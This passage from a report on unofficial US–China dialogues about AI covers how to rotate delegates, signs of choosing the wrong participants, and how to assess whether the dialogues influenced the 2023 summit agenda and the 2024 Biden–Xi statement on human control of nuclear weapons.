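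If the authorities refuse a participant permission to travel, an alternate can attend and gain experience, which makes a later handover easier. Repeated refusals do more harm because counterparts lose touch. Alternating meetings between the two countries helps, but some Chinese institutes limit repeat meetings with the same foreigner, which could still break up a stable group.

### Planning the succession

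People are easier to replace if they know from the start how long they are likely to stay. The plan below is for a delegation of eight that meets twice a year. The term lengths are rules of thumb, since no study seems to compare different rates of rotation.

| Seats | Usual stay | What to check before renewing |
|---|---|---|
| Head of delegation and deputy | Four to six rounds | Whether officials still listen to the head, and whether the deputy could take over |
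| Two policy specialists or former officials | About four rounds | Whether a relevant official has asked for their views since the last round |
| Four technical specialists | Two rounds, with two people replaced each time | Whether they have worked with current models in the past year |

Staggering the technical seats should ensure that two experienced specialists are present whenever two new ones join. If each returning specialist has a 70 per cent chance of attending, independently of the other, the chance that both will be absent is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if only one were returning. Returning specialists can tell newcomers which ideas the group has already tried and why it gave them up. The convener can also write a short record of earlier arguments, without names, but it won't show which ones people still feel strongly about.

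The two sides should avoid changing their leaders at the same time. When Primakov left the Dartmouth task force, Saunders stayed, so Primakov's successor, Chufrin, had a co-chair who knew the group's history. The Digital Economy Dialogue kept some continuity when its Chinese host changed. Hao Yeli chaired the original host, the Guanchao Cyber Forum. The China-U.S. Green Fund took over in 2022 and its chairman, Xu Lin, joined the dialogue, but Hao was still on the National Committee's list of members that winter.

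The convener should review every political member's access once a year, including that of founders and friends. The questions about recent briefings for a first invitation work just as well here. A member who no longer reaches anyone may still be worth keeping for good judgement or an unusually close relationship with a counterpart, but then someone else must be able to brief officials. Conveners tend to postpone this conversation, so it is better to hold it on a fixed date.

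Technical seats should rotate faster because their subject changes faster. The first text from the Digital Economy Dialogue had a section on the "Internet of Things" and mentioned AI only in passing. Six years later, the group was asking for talks on loss of control of AI. A specialist chosen for the first discussion might have had little to add to the later one. Even within AI, someone who last tested a model two years ago may not know which tests still work. Knowledge of how a ministry works lasts much longer, and so does the trust that lets two former officials phone each other in a crisis.

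The distinction has exceptions. An election can suddenly end a political member's access, and someone who knows how to design a fair audit may remain useful through many generations of models. Quick rotation also causes problems, because each new specialist needs permission to attend and learns things the group would like to keep private. One compromise is for each side to recruit six or seven specialists who take turns attending, so that someone who returns after a year away knows both the rules and the latest models.

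If the agenda outgrows the group altogether, it may be better to start a second one. Participants in the 2025 round suggested a separate dialogue on AI, focused on commercial uses and company safety practices. The Dartmouth task forces are a good precedent. A few members of the old group could join the new one to pass on what they know, and the other seats could go to people who work on AI every day.

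## Checking whether the right people came

A convener chooses participants by predicting what they will say and whom they will tell afterwards. The convener can start checking those predictions on the first morning and should continue for months, because some of the best evidence comes later.

### Signs during the meeting

None of these signs proves that the convener chose badly, so the last column gives another explanation to rule out first.

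| What happens | Likely selection error | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants keep repeating official positions | Too many people whose job is to defend policy | The group is new, or relations have just worsened |
| One person speaks for a whole delegation | Too wide a gap in rank, or colleagues who depend on that person | The others are less comfortable in English |
| Nobody can answer an important question | A missing function | Somebody knows but may not say |
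| Nobody objects to anything | A room of people who already agreed | Politeness on the first day |

If participants mostly repeat official positions in the first round, that is weak evidence that the wrong people came. Santoro (2022) reports in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that Chinese participants in the unofficial American–Chinese dialogues on nuclear weapons began mainly with "pre-cooked talking points". Substantive discussion took several years to develop. More senior and varied people then took part, including Chinese officers who dealt with nuclear weapons. A convener who had replaced everyone after two rounds might never have reached that stage.

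When participants recite policy, an invented scenario can show whether the people or the format is at fault. Jacquelyn Schneider told the Brookings Institution webinar that, for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, she wrote scenarios in which either country could have caused the accident. This meant nobody had a national position to defend. Santoro saw little problem-solving in the nuclear dialogues except during tabletop exercises. If participants still recite policy when the countries are imaginary, the convener has probably invited the wrong people.

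Silence is harder to interpret. At the same webinar, a journalist asked how American and Chinese approaches to military AI differed. "Crickets," said Schneider, who explained that nobody in the dialogue could speak for either country's military. She then described published American policy, but none of the three Chinese panellists took up the question. People are cautious at public events, so the panellists' silence doesn't show that the dialogue lacked expertise. If a question meets silence in a closed session, the convener should ask privately whether anyone knew the answer. If someone did, adding another expert won't help, but adding a retired officer who can speak more freely might.

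It is a good sign when compatriots disagree in front of the other side. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese member, told the webinar that current methods would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses human thinking). Xiao Qian replied that some Chinese scientists strongly believed it was coming. Disagreeing like this is easier when the government has no firm position on the subject, so a better test is whether anyone departs from their government's view when it has one.

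### Signs after the meeting

Within a month or two, the convener can ask which officials or employers have heard about the discussion. If none have, the delegation probably lacks access, whatever its members' biographies suggest. If officials listened but asked for nothing more, they may not have found the participants credible, or the group may have worked on a question that didn't interest them. A request for a second paper is a much better sign. In a technical dialogue, the equivalent sign is that a tester changes a test. If none does after several rounds, the companies may have sent people with no authority over testing.

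The convener should compare the two sides' answers. *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (Çuhadar, 2009) found that in initiatives on water and Jerusalem, an uneven flow of people and ideas into the negotiations was a barrier to transfer. If only the Chinese participants brief officials, the American delegation may need someone with better contacts.

It is harder to learn anything from an idea that never reappears in policy. Çuhadar found one case in which transfer affected the outcome. The participants had passed on their ideas effectively, the negotiators were open to outside information, and there was political will. A convener can influence the first by choosing people well, but has little control over the other two.

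Organisers can also learn from who accepts the next invitation. Santoro reports that the seniority and quality of Chinese participants in the nuclear dialogues fell sharply from 2018, and that much of the funding then disappeared. Relations were worsening, so the decline may reflect Beijing's level of interest more than how well organisers chose participants.

### Did Track II put AI on the 2023 summit agenda?

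The strongest claim for unofficial AI dialogues comes from an anonymous participant in the Thailand meeting, who told DefenseScoop that AI probably wouldn't have been among the results of the November 2023 summit without Track II. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed official talks on AI at that summit, and the participant thought unofficial dialogues had first made officials on both sides comfortable with such a complicated subject.

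The timing fits, since both that series and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had taken up AI by 2019. According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, the two governments had apparently seldom discussed military AI directly, so unofficial meetings were one of the few places to learn what the other side thought. The participant was also a former official who could talk to old colleagues. But the only specific briefings DefenseScoop describes took place around the Thailand meeting, six months after the summit.

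The two leaders might well have discussed AI even if no Track II dialogue had ever met, because officials had their own reasons to raise it. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the White House would seek a global accord that AI must never authorise the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Shortly before the summit, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, said that the White House wanted to discuss AI in nuclear command with China and that China had signalled interest in talks on rules for AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). By the time the leaders met, ChatGPT had been out for about a year, and Britain had held its AI Safety Summit two weeks earlier.

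The best evidence would be the documents in which officials first proposed AI for the summit. The claim that unofficial dialogues put AI on the agenda would be much stronger if those officials had resisted the subject until a participant briefed them, or if a memo cited a Track II finding. It would be much weaker if AI was in the first draft of the agenda before any briefing. Interviews with the people who drafted the agenda in both capitals would also help, provided the interviewer asked where the idea came from before mentioning Track II. It is reasonable to think that unofficial dialogues made the subject easier for some officials to handle, but nobody has yet shown that the leaders would otherwise have left it out.

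### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had never said this before. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the declaration was not a formal agreement.

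Two months later, Colin Kahl told the Brookings Institution webinar that the Track II teams had agreed on this principle and were proud that the presidents had endorsed it. He did not say that the teams' agreement had led to the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps to fund the dialogue, went further, saying that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

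Kahl's link has some support. In April 2024, seven months before the Lima meeting, a Brookings Institution commentary listed human control of nuclear decisions among the teams' shared understandings, so nobody invented the connection afterwards. Forrest's version is weaker because the teams published their glossary in August 2024, when the official negotiation was well under way, and the first six terms they had discussed concerned weapons, autonomy and how people work with machines.

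Washington didn't need Track II to suggest human control of nuclear weapons in 2024. According to Lawfare, the US government had already committed itself to this before the 2023 summit, which produced no joint statement on the subject. Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms* reported that Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to make similar statements in May 2024. Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the eventual joint statement took more than a year to negotiate.

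China's agreement is harder to explain. About two months before the Lima meeting, it had declined to join a multinational declaration in Seoul that covered the same point. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), a reporter asked what had changed, and Sullivan said he couldn't speak for Chinese decision-making. He later wrote that Beijing distrusts American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so agreeing would put China visibly at odds with Moscow.

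Track II could have contributed to the statement if Chinese experts who had already accepted the principle of human control assured their government that it was not a trap, but no public evidence shows that they did. Sullivan calls Track II valuable without crediting it for the statement, though negotiators may overrate their own work just as Track II participants do. Comparing the texts doesn't help much either, because two groups could easily arrive at "human control" separately. To settle the question, a researcher would need testimony from a Chinese official who remembers a briefing from these experts, or a Chinese draft that changed after one.

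A more recent case to study is the agreement between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military AI decisions, which Bessent announced on 20 November 2026, according to AsiaOne. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed by April 2024 that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. Anyone tracing that idea would do best to interview the officials soon, before they change jobs or forget who told them what.

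### Why it is hard to tell

Santoro calls questions about the real impact of the nuclear dialogues "unanswered and most certainly unanswerable". That may be too pessimistic, but AI dialogues have the same difficulties. Confidentiality keeps evaluators from reading what people said. There are perhaps a dozen series, and their different hosts and subjects make them hard to compare. Nobody can know whether the 2023 summit would have gone differently without them.

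The people who know most about a dialogue also have reasons to think well of it. Rouhana warns that participants may overrate a workshop to justify their effort, while organisers have careers and funding at stake. Organisers may also mistake trust among participants for trust between their societies. Kelman argued that his workshops had contributed to the Oslo accords between Israel and the Palestinians, but Rouhana found no clear empirical evidence for this and pointed to larger causes, such as the weakness of the Palestine Liberation Organization after the Gulf War.

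Formal reviews can have the same problem. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) assessed a Track 1.5 dialogue for the Pacific Forum, the institute that ran it, and a US defence agency sponsored the research. Its conclusions may be right, but the review is not independent. *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (Wheeler, 2014), published by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, concluded that such talks were worth continuing but that people shouldn't expect too much from them. It examined what Americans could learn about China's nuclear intentions, which is easier to judge than influence on policy.

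### Tracing an idea step by step

Tracing a dialogue's influence can work if enough people are willing to talk. Lieberfeld (2002), in *Evaluating the Contributions of Track-Two Diplomacy to Conflict Termination in South Africa*, found that meetings between white South Africans and the African National Congress in the late 1980s had directly influenced official decisions about negotiations. The study appeared more than a decade after those meetings, and a convener can't wait that long to choose the next delegation.

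*Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz and Hashem, 2022) offers a more practical method. Paffenholz and Hashem interviewed 31 people involved in peace efforts in Yemen and Syria and consulted another 25 in workshops. Few could describe in detail a successful transfer from unofficial to official talks, so the paper suggests asking what a group is trying to pass on, to whom and how, and comparing that plan with what happened. One interviewee's organisation had traced its influence through mentions in a UN envoy's briefings to the Security Council.

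Suppose an AI dialogue group sets out to define a reportable AI incident. An evaluator would look for a dated summary containing the definition, a participant who took it to a particular office, an official there who remembers it, and a later government draft that uses it. If the group never produced a definition, it may have lacked technical people. If nobody delivered the definition, the participants probably lacked access to officials. If the official remembers it but superiors rejected it, different participants might not have changed the result.

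The evaluator should interview the officials who were supposed to receive the idea, including any who declined a briefing, and ask where else they had heard it. It also helps to check whether the idea began with the dialogue's participants or with governments. In May 2026 Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS proposed extending the 2024 nuclear statement to other nuclear powers, according to Concordia AI's newsletter. If governments do this, Sun may deserve some credit, but the proposal builds on a statement two presidents had already made.

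Americans will seldom get such interviews in Beijing. *Taking Stock* suggests a way round this, with separate assessments of the American–Chinese nuclear dialogue by Brad Roberts and Yao Yunzhu. A funder could commission a similar pair for an AI dialogue every few years, preferably from people who had never taken part.

### A short review after each round

Between such assessments, a convener can do something much simpler:

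1. Before the meeting, write one line on what each seat should contribute and what kind of office or company should hear the results.
2. Within a week of the meeting, have someone who didn't choose the participants speak to each of them for 15 minutes. The reviewer asks which question nobody could answer, what they heard that they couldn't have read in an official statement, whether their own delegation disagreed about anything, and what expertise was missing.
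3. Three months later, have each co-convener ask their own side whether anyone briefed officials or changed something at work, and whether anyone asked for more.
4. Compare the answers with the original list and write one page on which functions the group filled and which it lacked.

The page should contain no names, quotations or account of the discussion. An anonymous questionnaire wouldn't protect people in a delegation of eight, because a comment about biology could be traced to the only biologist. Conversation is safer, as long as the reviewer destroys the notes once the page is finished. The reviewer should write "a ministry responsible for AI" without naming the office or the person who went there. Chinese participants may be unable to discuss their briefings, and the reviewer should not press them. One of Paffenholz and Hashem's interviewees warned that monitoring must never put participants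 in danger.

The funder should receive only this page. It should not make grants depend on the number of briefings, because participants would soon arrange pointless ones. Some dialogues exist mainly to keep people in contact, so a round without briefings is not necessarily a failure. If the same function is missing twice in a row, the convener should fill it before sending the next invitations.
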